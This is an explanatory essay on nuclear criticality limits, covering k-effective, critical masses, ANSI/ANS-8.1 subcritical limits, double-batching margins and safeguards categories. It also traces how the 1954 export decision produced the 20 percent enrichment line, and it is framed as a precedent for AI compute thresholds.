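# Limits on nuclear material quantity, enrichment and criticality, and their use as a model for AI thresholds

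## Chain reactions, enrichment and the three purposes of nuclear limits

Uranium and plutonium fuel power stations, but they can also be used in a bomb or, if handled carelessly, release a burst of radiation that kills the people in the room. Governments and plant operators therefore put numerical limits on them. Some limits cap the kilograms in a single vessel, some determine how heavily a storeroom must be guarded, and some set the size of loss that international inspectors aim to detect. Engineers and officials settled most of these numbers between the 1940s and 1980. In the 2020s governments began to set comparable limits for artificial intelligence, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (its training compute), and the nuclear limits are the obvious precedent to compare them with.

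### Fission and k-effective

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. Each fission releases energy, radiation and a few neutrons, which are uncharged particles from inside the nucleus. A neutron that hits another nucleus may split it too, releasing more neutrons that can continue the chain. Many neutrons cause no further fission because they escape through the surface of the material or enter a nucleus that absorbs them without splitting.

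*Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates the balance with 100 neutrons in uranium metal. Half of them leak out. Nuclei absorb the other 50, and 80 percent of those absorptions cause fission, which makes 40 fissions. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so the next generation also has 100 neutrons. If the pieces of metal are moved closer together so that only 40 neutrons leak, the 60 absorptions cause 48 fissions, which release 120 neutrons.

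The ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before is called k-effective, or k. It is 1.0 in the first arrangement and 1.2 in the second. Below 1 the system is subcritical and the chain dies out. At exactly 1 it is critical, and above 1 it is supercritical. After *n* generations a starting population has multiplied by k to the power *n*, so small differences in k soon become large ones. Starting from 1,000 neutrons:

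| k | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 599 | 6 | none |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,105 | 2,705 | about 21 million |

A generation lasts around a thousandth of a second in a slow system, such as uranium dissolved in water, and far less in solid metal. About 0.7 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds or tens of seconds after the fission, and this small delayed share allows reactor operators to hold k near 1 and control the reaction. At a k of 1.01, the immediate neutrons alone still give a ratio of 1.003. The growth is then slower than the number of generations alone would suggest, but still too fast for anyone to intervene. It ends when heat pushes k back down. Schlesser notes that such a burst usually does little or no mechanical damage, though the radiation has killed people nearby. An unintended self-sustaining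 chain reaction of this kind is called a criticality accident.

So nature does draw one line in this subject, at k = 1, and no committee had any say in it.

### Why a critical mass is not a constant

Most limits are limits on mass, because people can weigh what is in a drum but can't read k off a scale. These limits are based on the critical mass, the smallest mass that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape, density and surroundings. Because critical mass depends on those conditions, it is dangerous to treat it as a fixed property of the material, like a melting point.

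*Criticality Safety Basics for INL FMHs and CSOs* (2012), an Idaho National Laboratory study guide for the people who handle fissile material and the officers who supervise them, gives the critical mass of a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal as about 46.8 kg. Surrounding the sphere with a foot of water reduces the critical mass to 22.8 kg. If the uranium is instead dissolved in water, in the proportion most favourable to a chain reaction, 0.80 kg is enough, which is less than the bare sphere's mass by a factor of nearly sixty.

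Water acts as both a reflector and a moderator in this example. Around the outside, it reflects escaping neutrons back into the uranium. Many ordinary things reflect neutrons, including concrete, wood, paraffin and the human body, so a worker who leans over a vessel can raise its k. Mixed in with the uranium, water acts as a moderator by slowing neutrons down. A neutron keeps nearly all its speed when it bounces off a heavy nucleus, but a hydrogen nucleus has about the same mass as the neutron and takes up much of its energy, as one marble does when it hits another. According to Schlesser, a uranium-235 nucleus is roughly a hundred times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a fast one.

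Adding water can also reduce the danger by raising the critical mass. Schlesser gives figures for highly enriched uranium surrounded by water, from solid metal to dilute solution. The metal goes critical at about 22 kg of uranium-235. Mixing in a little water raises this to about 23 kg, because the atoms are farther apart and more neutrons escape. With more water, the slowing of neutrons outweighs this effect, and the critical mass falls to about 800 grams at a concentration of 50 grams per litre, in a sphere of solution about 31 cm across. With still more water, the hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons and the critical mass rises again. Below about 11 grams per litre, no amount of solution will go critical.

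Shape matters because neutrons escape through surfaces, and a sphere has the least surface for its volume. A ball of plutonium that is just critical when surrounded by water is about the size of a baseball. The same metal formed into a rod one centimetre thick would be 3.82 metres long, with more than five times the surface and a k below 0.1. Safety engineers therefore build tall, thin tanks. Spacing also matters because two vessels that are each safe alone can exchange neutrons and go critical when placed side by side. Absorbers such as boron and cadmium matter too, because they remove neutrons.

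A limit in kilograms therefore always depends on conditions, even when they aren't printed next to it. The American standard, which *Verification of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1-2014* (Bowen and Greene, 2021) traces back to 1964, has separate limits for different conditions. In the 1998 edition, *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Materials Outside Reactors* (American Nuclear Society), one table gives a limit of 88 kg of uranium-235 for uranium dioxide that contains no more than 1.5 percent water by weight and has no more than half its full density. If it were dissolved in water, 88 kg of uranium-235 would be 110 times the smallest amount that can go critical.

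### Enrichment, uranium-233 and plutonium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment is the process of raising the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the resulting percentage. Regulators classify enriched uranium as low-enriched uranium (LEU) if it is below 20 percent uranium-235 and as highly enriched uranium (HEU) if it is at 20 percent or above.

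The higher the enrichment, the smaller the critical mass. Idaho National Laboratory gives the example of its own research reactor, which ran on about 7.5 kg of uranium-235 when the fuel was roughly 70 percent enriched and about 9.0 kg after a change to fuel enriched to almost 20 percent. Because the less enriched fuel contains much more uranium-238, the total uranium in the core rose from about 11 kg to about 45 kg.

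Uranium-233 and plutonium hardly exist in nature. Reactors make uranium-233 from thorium and plutonium from uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, classes plutonium, uranium-233 and HEU as "direct use" material in its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, meaning that a state could make an explosive from the material without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor. LEU, natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are "indirect use" because they would need one of those steps first.

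For uranium-233 diluted with uranium-238, the usual dividing line is 12 percent, rather than the 20 percent used for uranium-235. The National Research Council's *Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains that the critical mass is about the same at these two concentrations. The 12 percent limit therefore follows from the choice of 20 percent for uranium-235. Plutonium containing 80 percent or more of the isotope plutonium-238 falls outside the direct-use class. The National Research Council thinks the IAEA apparently made this exception to avoid complications for makers of spacecraft power sources. The isotope's heat would also make a weapon harder to build, so the exception has some physical basis, but the 80 percent figure looks much like an administrative convenience.

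### Diversion, theft and accident

Limits on these materials serve three purposes, and much confusion comes from treating a limit set for one purpose as if it served another.

Diversion occurs when a state itself takes material from a peaceful programme to make weapons. The IAEA's inspection and accounting system, known as safeguards, exists to detect this. Its central number is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot exclude the possibility of making an explosive device. For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The IAEA warns that significant quantities "should not be confused with critical masses". A state can own 25 kg without breaking any rule, and inspectors use the figure to set the size of loss they plan to detect.

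Theft involves a different adversary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) notes that each state is responsible for protecting its own material against thieves and terrorists, and that the IAEA has no legal power over this protection. The IAEA does publish recommendations, with a table that sorts material into three categories of protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) copies the table into its export rules. In NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU belongs in Category I, the strictest. Unlike the significant quantities, the table also divides material at 10 percent enrichment. Uranium containing 10 kg or more of uranium-235 is in Category II if it is enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent, and in Category III if it is enriched to less than 10 percent.

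A criticality accident can happen without an adversary, through a mistake with a valve or a bucket. A plant must not exceed the limit set to prevent such accidents, because nobody has shown that the system will stay subcritical beyond it.

Two lots of HEU show how far apart the three purposes can pull:

| Purpose of the limit | 4 kg of uranium-235, dissolved in water | 85 kg of uranium-235, as dry low-density oxide |
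|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Five times the minimum critical mass | Just inside the 88 kg limit |
| Guarding against theft | Category II | Category I, 17 times over |
| Detecting diversion | Less than a sixth of a significant quantity | More than three significant quantities |

The first lot could kill a technician unless the plant controls it by some other means, such as thin tanks, but it falls below the thresholds for the strictest guarding and for the inspectors' target. The second lot can be stored safely on a shelf, but it is the kind of material a thief or a weapons programme would want.

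Enrichment thresholds can mislead in the same way. The uranium that went critical at the JCO plant in Japan in 1999 was 18.8 percent enriched, which safeguards inspectors class as low-enriched uranium (LEU), the less worrying category. Idaho National Laboratory lists this case, along with one at 6.5 percent, under the warning that lower enriched systems "are not automatically critically safe".

### Bright lines and judgement

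A bright line, such as a speed limit, is a numerical limit that triggers a fixed response when crossed, without case-by-case judgement. The alternative is a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, which somebody has to apply to the facts each time.

A bright-line rule is appealing because a busy person can follow it. At the Idaho laboratory, a fuel element for one of the reactors may contain at most 1,085 grams of uranium-235. A rule of three elements at a time therefore keeps a handler to at most 3,255 grams, and the handler only has to count the elements. Most of the limits there also assume either pure uranium-235 or the highest enrichment that could credibly be present in the area. When the research reactor changed fuels, staff kept using the limits for the 70 percent fuel, even for elements enriched to under 20 percent. Those limits were somewhat stricter than necessary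 for the less enriched elements, but one strict set was simpler to use than two accurate sets.

Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos criticality specialist, distrusted rules of this sort when someone far from the plant wrote them. In a 1972 report that Schlesser reprints, he argued that inflexible rules prevent designers from using better solutions and lead to awkward operations, which encourage people to improvise. He also argued that detailed control from a distance makes people at the plant less alert, because they come to assume that someone else is looking after them. Paxton wanted professional standards that allowed several ways to achieve the same safe result.

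This is persuasive for accidents, where the supervisor beside the tank knows the most and has every reason to want it subcritical. It applies badly to diversion, where the party with the best local knowledge is the one under suspicion, and an inspector who must judge each case on its merits would have to argue it with that party. Theft falls between the two, and the guarding table combines fixed limits with judgment. It sets firm kilogram limits for fresh material but lets a state weigh the circumstances and assign spent fuel to another category.

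Nuclear limits depend partly on physics and partly on choice. The critical value, k = 1, is purely a matter of physics. So are the minimum critical masses, though the figures for them are only as good as the measurements and calculations behind them. Greene (2025), in *Comparison Calculations of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1*, describes a review under way of whether newer nuclear data and computer codes require changes to the American limits. How far below critical a plant should stay is an informed choice.

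Physics and judgment are harder to separate in the guarding and safeguards limits. No physical threshold lies at 5 kg or 25 kg, but the limits for uranium-235 and uranium-233 differ by ratios similar to that of their critical masses. As metal in water, the critical masses are 22.8 and 7.6 kg, a ratio of 3. The significant quantities are 25 and 8 kg, a ratio of about 3.1, and the Category I thresholds are 5 and 2 kg, a ratio of 2.5. The resemblance may be partly luck, since rounding to convenient figures could produce similar ratios. Still, it suggests that physics influenced the proportions between materials, while people set the levels themselves by deciding how much risk to accept.

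## How safe quantities were derived from critical experiments, 1940s to 1960s

The United States built the first plants to handle enriched uranium and plutonium in bulk before anyone had measured how much of either would go critical in them. Physicists discovered fission in January 1939, and by the summer of 1945 the country was running an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three plutonium-producing reactors with a chemical processing plant at Hanford, Washington. In a 1985 lecture that Schlesser reprints, Hugh Paxton recalled that the designers had no criticality guidance, because the experiments needed to produce it required enriched uranium and plutonium that did not yet exist. The Hanford processing plant had enough spare capacity for its operators to run it cautiously until the measurements were available.

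### Measuring the approach to criticality

In early 1946 a team from Oak Ridge went to Los Alamos to make some of the first measurements. They worried that uranium gas in the enrichment plant might condense, or react with damp air leaking in, and build up. To imitate such a deposit, they stacked one-inch cubes of a uranium compound in plastic, mixed in polyethylene blocks to supply hydrogen, and packed paraffin around part of the stack as a reflector.

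In experiments of this kind, the physicists put a neutron source in the pile, set up a counter, and add material a little at a time. As k rises towards 1, the chains started by the source get longer. Each source neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 2 at a k of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Because the count grows without limit as the pile nears critical, experimenters plot its reciprocal, which falls towards zero. Suppose the counter reads five times its starting rate with 600 grams in the pile and ten times with 700 grams. The reciprocals are 0.2 and 0.1, and a straight line through them reaches zero at 800 grams. This gives the experimenter an estimate of the critical mass before reaching it, and smaller additions can refine the estimate.

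Real data are messier. *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, the start-up plan for a small solution reactor, gives a predicted critical mass with an uncertainty of ±50 grams (about 7 percent) and notes that electrical noise in the console switches was causing false counts. In a plot Paxton showed from the loading of a storage vault, one point is off the line, apparently because four people were standing in the corridor.

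Early experimenters worked by hand until the second fatal accident, when a piece of reflector slipped into place around a ball of plutonium and the radiation killed the physicist Louis Slotin. Los Alamos then ran its experiments remotely, and Oak Ridge and later Hanford used shielded cells. Experiments still occasionally overshot. *Criticality Accidents* describes one in which a sphere of uranium solution, surrounded by water, went supercritical during a remote manipulation after the operators had noticed air trapped in a tube. About 100 cubic centimetres of solution spilled, and nobody's dosimeter read more than 5 milliroentgens, a trivial dose.

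The counters used in critical experiments can seldom give warning of an accident in a working plant. Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues explained why in *Nuclear Safety Guide* (1957), the first such guide available outside the American atomic energy programme. A useful reading needs a strong source and careful placing of the source, counter and material, which is rarely possible in a working plant. Without them, the signal stays low until the system is already supercritical. They concluded that radiation detectors are important after an accident but can't predict one.

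They also showed how small the margins are near criticality, using the example of a 10-inch cylinder of concentrated uranium solution inside a neutron reflector. With 2.2 kg of uranium-235, its k is 0.9. Adding 900 grams makes it critical, and adding only 67 grams more makes it uncontrollable, because the neutrons released immediately by fission are then enough to sustain the chain reaction.

### From measured points to curves

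Paxton, Thomas and colleagues (1964) compiled critical data from several laboratories, dating back to 1945, and showed which measurements the *Nuclear Safety Guide* was based on. Such data are usually plotted as curves against concentration. The *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide* (Pruvost and Paxton, 1996), the successor to the 1957 guide, plots four curves for each material: the critical mass of a sphere, the critical volume of a sphere, the critical diameter of an infinitely long cylinder, and the critical thickness of an infinitely wide slab.

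The curves reach their minimums at different concentrations. The smallest critical mass of uranium-235 in water is about 800 grams, in a sphere of about 15 litres. A much smaller vessel can go critical if the solution is more concentrated, but it then holds more uranium. The worst-case concentration for a mass limit is therefore different from that for a limit on vessel size. At the dilute end, all four curves rise steeply as they approach the concentration below which no quantity can go critical. Pruvost and Paxton calculate this concentration as 12.1 grams of uranium-235 per litre for a simple mixture of highly enriched metal and water.

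Nobody can build an endless cylinder, so its diameter has to come from calculation. Neutron theory supplies a quantity called the buckling, which depends only on what the material is made of and gives the critical size for any simple shape. For a sphere of radius R and a long cylinder of radius r, the condition is

π / (R + d) = 2.405 / (r + d)

where d is a small correction for neutrons near the surface. Callihan and colleagues used 5.5 cm for solutions surrounded by thick water. Their strictest volume limit for uranium-235 solution was 4.8 litres, a sphere 10.5 cm in radius. The formula turns that into a cylinder about 13.4 cm, or 5.3 inches, across. The guide prints 5.0 inches.

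The rounding down was typical of the guide's caution. Callihan and colleagues admitted that "we do not know how to calculate critical masses accurately", even for simple shapes, and that they had filled many gaps in the data with extremely conservative estimates. The guide resulted from meetings at the Rocky Flats plant in October 1955 and at Hanford in June 1956. When participants disagreed about a rule, they generally adopted the stricter version.

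### From a critical value to a subcritical limit

This work led to a more formal American standard, ANSI/ANS-8.1. Its predecessor dates from 1958 and became American National Standard N6.1 in 1964. An expanded version followed in 1969, and the standard got its present name in the 1983 revision. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the 2014 edition in November 2018.

The standard lists subcritical limits, which are critical values reduced to allow for errors in the experiments and calculations behind them. Pruvost and Paxton give the reduction as 0.02 in k. Their rule of thumb for highly enriched uranium is that, near critical, a 1 percent change in k corresponds to a change of about 3 percent in mass, so the reduction is about 6 percent of the mass. The limit for uranium-235 in solution is 0.76 kg, which implies a critical mass of about 0.81 kg, close to the 0.80 kg that Idaho National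 Laboratory teaches its staff.

The main limits for water solutions are these:

| Limit | Uranium-235 (as uranyl fluoride) | Plutonium-239 (as plutonium nitrate) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.76 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Diameter of cylinder | 13.7 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Thickness of slab | 4.4 cm | 5.5 cm |
| Volume | 5.5 litres | 7.3 litres |
| Concentration | 11.6 g per litre | 7.3 g per litre |

Pruvost and Paxton took their figures from the standard as it stood after 1983. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.4.3* reprints the figures from the 2014 edition with the publisher's permission, and the two sets match in every entry above.

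These are single-parameter limits: keeping to any one of them prevents criticality, as long as the solution stays uniform and the surroundings reflect no more neutrons than a thick layer of water would. A pipe 13.7 cm across can be any length and hold uranium solution of any concentration. A tank can be any size if the solution in it stays below 11.6 grams per litre. If the mixture might be uneven, the mass limits drop to 0.70 kg for uranium-235 and 0.45 kg for plutonium-239.

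Plutonium has lower limits than uranium for mass and concentration, but uranium has the lower limit for pipe diameter. The difference is partly chemical, because the nitrogen in a nitrate absorbs some neutrons. The diameter limit for uranium as a nitrate is 14.4 cm.

The limits depend on what surrounds the vessel. Thick concrete directly against it reflects more neutrons than water does, so in that case Pruvost and Paxton multiply the mass limit by 0.90 and the cylinder diameter limit by 0.80. This lowers the maximum pipe diameter from 13.7 cm to 11 cm. Beryllium, graphite and heavy water need their own evaluation.

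For low-enriched uranium, the same limits are safe but stricter than necessary. At 5 percent enrichment, the mass limit for uranyl fluoride solution rises to 1.64 kg of uranium-235, and the maximum pipe diameter nearly doubles, to 26.6 cm. A plant that uses the wider pipe has to control enrichment as well as diameter, which means strict labelling and records for everything that goes into the pipe.

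### Room for a second batch

The subcritical limit allows for errors in the data, but the standard explicitly excludes errors by people. The classic example is double batching, where a worker puts a second batch into a vessel that already holds one. Plants have to include their own allowance for human error in the operating limit, which is the figure workers follow.

For uranium-235 in water, the whole descent from the measured value looks like this:

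| Step | Uranium-235 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest critical mass | 0.81 kg | Experiment, worked back from the limit |
| Subcritical limit | 0.76 kg | 0.02 off k, about 6 percent off the mass |
| Half the subcritical limit | 0.38 kg | Two batches must fit under the limit |
| Permitted batch | 0.35 kg | The 1957 guide's figure |
| Two batches by mistake | 0.70 kg | Subcritical, at about 86 percent of the critical mass |
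| Three batches by mistake | 1.05 kg | Above the critical mass |

The rule of thumb gives a k of roughly 0.95 after a double batch. The gap between 0.35 and 0.38 kg also allows for some weighing error. If both batches were 8 percent heavier than the scales showed, the total would still be just under 0.76 kg. A third batch would exceed the critical mass, so the allowance covers only one mistake of this kind, and something else has to prevent a second.

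The 1957 guide's 0.35 kg is less than half the standard's 0.76 kg because the guide's figure includes a double-batch allowance, with a safety factor of slightly more than 2. Callihan and colleagues included it because they were writing partly for organisations that handled little fissile material and might lack a specialist. The standard leaves that allowance to the plant, so its higher figure does not mean the rules had been relaxed. The guide later moved in the same direction, and the description of *Nuclear safety guide TID-7016 Revision 2*, published in 1978, contrasts it with the "intentionally conservative" earlier versions.

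Institutions have chosen different safety margins at this last step. A 1993 US Department of Energy (DOE) standard quotes a rule from the department's Idaho office that limits a batch to 75 percent of the critical mass, or 45 percent if over-batching is credible. For uranium-235 in water, 45 percent is 0.36 kg, almost the same as the 1957 figure. Where over-batching can be ruled out, the Idaho rule allows about 0.61 kg, 16 percent more than the 0.525 kg in the 1957 guide, although the critical masses behind the two limits agree to about 1 percent.

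Where a plant does not calculate k, Canada's CNSC limits uranium-235 to 0.70 kg under both normal and credible abnormal conditions. If a double batch is credible, each batch can be at most 0.35 kg, which matches the older limit but is derived differently.

DOE also gives a worked example for plutonium in casks of radioactive waste, with a critical value of 405 grams and an operating limit of 160 grams. The critical value is lower than the 480 grams that ANSI/ANS-8.1 lists as subcritical in solution, presumably because the waste could contain better moderators or reflectors than water. Anyone who applied the 480-gram limit to these casks without checking its conditions could have exceeded the critical value without any operating error.

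### Why plants prefer to control the shape

ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends relying, where practicable, on equipment with limited dimensions rather than on administrative rules. Engineers call this approach favourable geometry. A batch limit works only if workers weigh the material correctly and keep track of what is already in the vessel every time, whereas a pipe too narrow to go critical does not depend on those steps. The slab limit is also used to design catch basins, so that a leak spreads into a layer too thin to sustain a chain reaction.

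The drawback of narrow pipes is that they take up a lot of space. One metre of 13.7 cm pipe holds less than 15 litres, so storing 1,000 litres takes about 68 metres, in well-spaced lengths. A vessel's shape can also stop preventing criticality if the vessel bulges or corrodes, or if the solution ends up somewhere else. In a case from course proceedings edited by O'Dell (1974), uranium solution leaked from safe 5-inch pipes into a 22-inch drum and went critical there.

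Limiting the concentration of a solution allows a plant to use large tanks, but 1,000 litres at only 5 grams of uranium-235 per litre contain 5 kg, about six times the smallest critical mass. The tank is safe as long as the solution stays dilute, but evaporation, precipitation or a stray layer of solvent can concentrate the uranium. Safety therefore depends on accurate sampling and chemical analysis.

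Neutron absorbers were the least popular option in 1957. Operators had to mix them evenly into the solution for a predictable effect, then remove them to purify the product. Absorbers could also raise k instead of lowering it. Callihan and colleagues point out that a cadmium coating does this on an otherwise bare, thin-walled vessel by reflecting neutrons back in, although the same coating lowers k under water. Solid absorbers later proved more practical. Plants can pack a large tank with rings of boron-containing glass. When the glass fills 24 percent of the tank, the limit for enriched uranium solution is 270 grams per litre, more than twenty times the ordinary concentration limit. The rings need regular checks to confirm that they are still in place and still contain their boron.

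Criticality control and security can conflict over how containers are spaced. Pruvost and Paxton note that security staff may want containers close together in one place that is easy to protect, while criticality control would spread them out. The two programmes can also help each other, since an inventory check meant to detect missing material may find an unexpected deposit of it inside the equipment.

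### Why the measured limits have held up

These limits are unusually firm because experimenters deliberately produced criticality and measured where it began. They could do so because criticality is repeatable, shielding or distance protects people, and an overshoot in solution normally shuts itself down with little damage. Few other safety limits are based on such direct measurements. Engineers who set limits for rare disasters usually have to extrapolate from milder events.

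CNSC, following the American standard, still requires subcritical limits to be based on experimental data where applicable data exist. Otherwise a plant may calculate the limits, but only with a method it has checked against critical experiments. Checking one computer program against another does not count. The 1946 pile of cubes has served as such an experimental check. Calculations at the time could not handle its patchwork structure reliably, but a later program that follows simulated neutrons one at a time calculated its k as 0.999, close to the true value of 1.

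The accident record in processing plants also suggests that the numbers were sound. Pruvost and Paxton reviewed eight criticality accidents in American and British plants and found that all of them came from misused equipment or from procedures that were inadequate or not followed. None came from faulty criticality data or a misreading of it. The sample is small, but over several decades of operation a seriously wrong number would have had many chances to cause an accident.

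The limits are firm only near the conditions tested in experiments. Plant conditions rarely match those in the laboratory, and Pruvost and Paxton complain that very few published experiments include any analysis of uncertainty, so someone has to judge how far a result can be extended. For mixtures of plutonium and natural uranium, where the data gave less support, the committee that wrote a related standard used a margin of 0.05 in k, the neutron multiplication factor, instead of 0.02.

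One early rule for storing fissile metal extended experimental results too far. In 1947 Los Alamos measured arrays of up to 27 pieces of the metal in concrete vaults, and tried to generalise from them with a rule that treated a whole array as a single lump of lower density. Later experiments at Oak Ridge showed that the rule fitted large arrays poorly. It had required more space between the pieces than necessary, which wasted storage room but did not reduce safety.

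## The 1954 export rule and the origin of the 20 percent line

The 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium goes back to a decision about exports. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should contribute uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency for peaceful use. This proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, broke sharply with the Truman administration's policy of keeping the American monopoly for as long as possible. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) describes the speech as partly propaganda, meant to calm fear of the atom at home and show a peaceful side of American policy abroad. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could spare the uranium more easily than the Soviet Union could. Another motive was commercial,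 since a country that bought a small American research reactor might later buy an American power station.

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in May 1954 that spreading power reactors would also spread material for weapons. In August the US National Security Council still recommended helping other countries build research reactors, provided the fuel was not of "weapons quality", a term nobody had defined.

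### Hafstad's two conditions

Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a definition in a secret draft memorandum, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. The draft is undated, but its references place it between August and October 1954. Hafstad wrote that there had been "no official determination" of which enrichments counted as weapons quality, and he went through the possibilities.

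The strictest limit would have been about 5 percent. Hafstad estimated that below this enrichment, no amount of uranium could support a nuclear explosion. The next option was 10 percent. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that uranium at this level was unsuitable for any practical weapon, although Hafstad added that "no definite upper limit can be set". Above 10 percent, he reasoned, the United States could still prevent a weapon by restricting how much uranium it supplied.

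Hafstad therefore recommended two rules. Uranium enriched to 10 percent or less would be acceptable in any amount. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent would be acceptable only if a country's total holding stayed under a cap that fell as enrichment rose. At 20 percent the cap was about 31 kg of uranium, containing 6.2 kg of uranium-235. He conceded that this might in theory be enough for one small weapon, but thought that making one would take "the utmost ingenuity".

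The cap on quantity was easy to overlook because the memorandum that proposed it left it out of the opening summary. The summary lists the reactors that could be exported on the understanding that uranium enriched to 20 percent or less is not of weapons quality. Without the cap, the summary describes roughly the rule that exists today.

### The trade with reactor performance

A research reactor is mainly a source of neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to about 93 percent, which the commission did not intend to export. A reactor running on less enriched uranium needs more uranium-235 in its core because the extra uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, as with the fuel change at the Idaho research reactor. It must also run at higher power to give experimenters the same supply of neutrons.

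The memorandum compares existing American designs with versions adapted to 20 percent fuel. The last column here follows from its figures:

| Design | Uranium-235, 93 percent fuel | Uranium-235, 20 percent fuel | Total uranium, 20 percent fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor | 4.6 kg | 5.75 kg | about 29 kg |
| "Swimming pool" reactor | 2.4 kg | 3.0 kg | 15 kg |
| Argonne heavy-water reactor | 1.15 kg | 1.4 kg | 7 kg |

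Going down to 20 percent thus required only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235. Below that level the requirement climbed sharply in most designs, and at 10 percent a reactor might need two or three times as much as at 93 percent. For the more powerful reactors, a matching increase in power would have been expensive. Brown and Glaser conclude that the 20 percent limit was meant to preserve reactor performance and keep costs down, and the cap on quantity to offset the extra weapon risk. The memorandum supports their conclusion because it gives the sharp rise in fuel needs below 20 percent as the reason for offering limited quantities at up to that level. The technical reason for putting the line near 20 percent therefore came from reactor engineering.

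A limit of 10 percent would have worked for some customers. One popular type of reactor, the "water boiler", was a small tank of dissolved uranium salt. The Atomic Energy Commission draft describes a 10 percent version that needed 0.9 kg of uranium-235, almost the same as the 0.89 kg in the existing reactor at 88 percent. The draft also says that most of the exported material could probably be distributed at 10 percent or less if necessary. If the commission had accepted weaker or more expensive versions of the larger reactors, it could have set a single enrichment limit that needed no cap.

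The same table shows that one core for the Materials Testing Reactor would have used nearly all of a country's 31 kg cap. The memorandum gives a fuel cycle of 32 days for that version, so refuelling would soon have taken the country over the limit unless it returned the used fuel just as quickly. Hafstad expected most customers to need much less. He asked for 100 kg of uranium-235 to start the whole programme, which he thought would supply between three and fifty facilities.

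### Weapon-grade exports and the return to 20 percent

Customers wanted more than Hafstad had expected. American companies sold several reactors based on the Materials Testing Reactor, typically with 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent enriched uranium in the core. Brazil and Germany started theirs in 1957, and Denmark in 1958. A country with more than one such facility would have exceeded the cap almost at once.

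In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. This made Hafstad's cap unworkable, because at that enrichment it would have allowed each country too little fuel to run any reactor in the megawatt range. Many reactors that had started on low-enriched fuel switched to highly enriched uranium (HEU). Scientists wanted more intense neutron beams and longer-lasting fuel, according to von Hippel's *A Comprehensive Approach to Elimination of Highly-Enriched-Uranium From All Nuclear-Reactor Fuel Cycles* (2004). The United States exported almost 2.7 tonnes of HEU in 1967, and its total exports reached almost 18 tonnes by 1978.

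For twenty years, the 20 percent line did not limit what the United States exported, so its present standing can't be based on continuous practice since 1954.

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped to supply, and it led the United States government to re-examine these exports. In 1978 the American and Soviet governments each started a programme to convert foreign reactors to fuel of lower enrichment. The American engineers wanted a replacement fuel with the same shape and working life, so that operators would not have to rebuild anything. This required more than five times as much uranium in each fuel plate. The old fuels held 0.5 to 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. Uranium metal holds almost 19 grams, but it swells as fission gas builds up inside it. By about 1990 a uranium-silicon compound had raised the density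 to 4.8 grams, enough for most of the foreign reactors that the United States supplied.

By the end of 2003 the American programme had converted 31 reactors, 11 of them in the United States. The Soviet programme lowered the fuel enrichment to 36 percent in most of the reactors it had exported, then ran out of money, leaving those reactors with fuel that still counts as HEU.

In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed that the research reactors it licensed switch to low-enriched fuel when it became available, to reduce the risk of theft or diversion of material that could be used in a weapon. The final rule, issued in 1986, applied only where the federal government paid for the conversion, and von Hippel puts the cost at $0.4 million to $1.6 million for each university reactor. In 1992 Congress barred exports of highly enriched uranium to research reactors that could run on less enriched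 fuel. It allowed exports to other research reactors only if the operator promised to switch once a suitable fuel existed.

The conversion programme aimed only to get enrichment back under 20 percent. Brown and Glaser found that nobody running it considered restoring the limit on how much material each country could hold.

### From export advice to law

The 20 percent line had meanwhile entered domestic law separately. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission organised a new study, dated December 1966, to give a technical basis for how American companies should account for and guard nuclear material. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, trace a set of security rules to this study. The rules exempted any quantity of uranium enriched below 20 percent. Hafstad, by contrast, had applied the words "in any amount" only to uranium enriched to 10 percent or less.

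Kemp and colleagues date the NRC's adoption of 20 percent to a rule of July 1979, but the notice in the Federal Register (1979) suggests that the line already existed. It describes the security rules then in force as applying mainly to "strategic" material, which for uranium meant enrichment to 20 percent or more in uranium-235. The 1979 rule added protection for smaller amounts of strategic material and for uranium below the line. For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, it required a middle level of security from 10 kg of uranium-235, as in the IAEA's guarding table, and a low level between 1 and 10 kg.

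This brought back a kind of quantity limit, but it determined only how well a licensee had to guard the material, not how much anyone could own. It was also looser than the 1954 cap. The most a country could hold under Hafstad's rule, which contained 6.2 kg of uranium-235, would have fallen into the low category.

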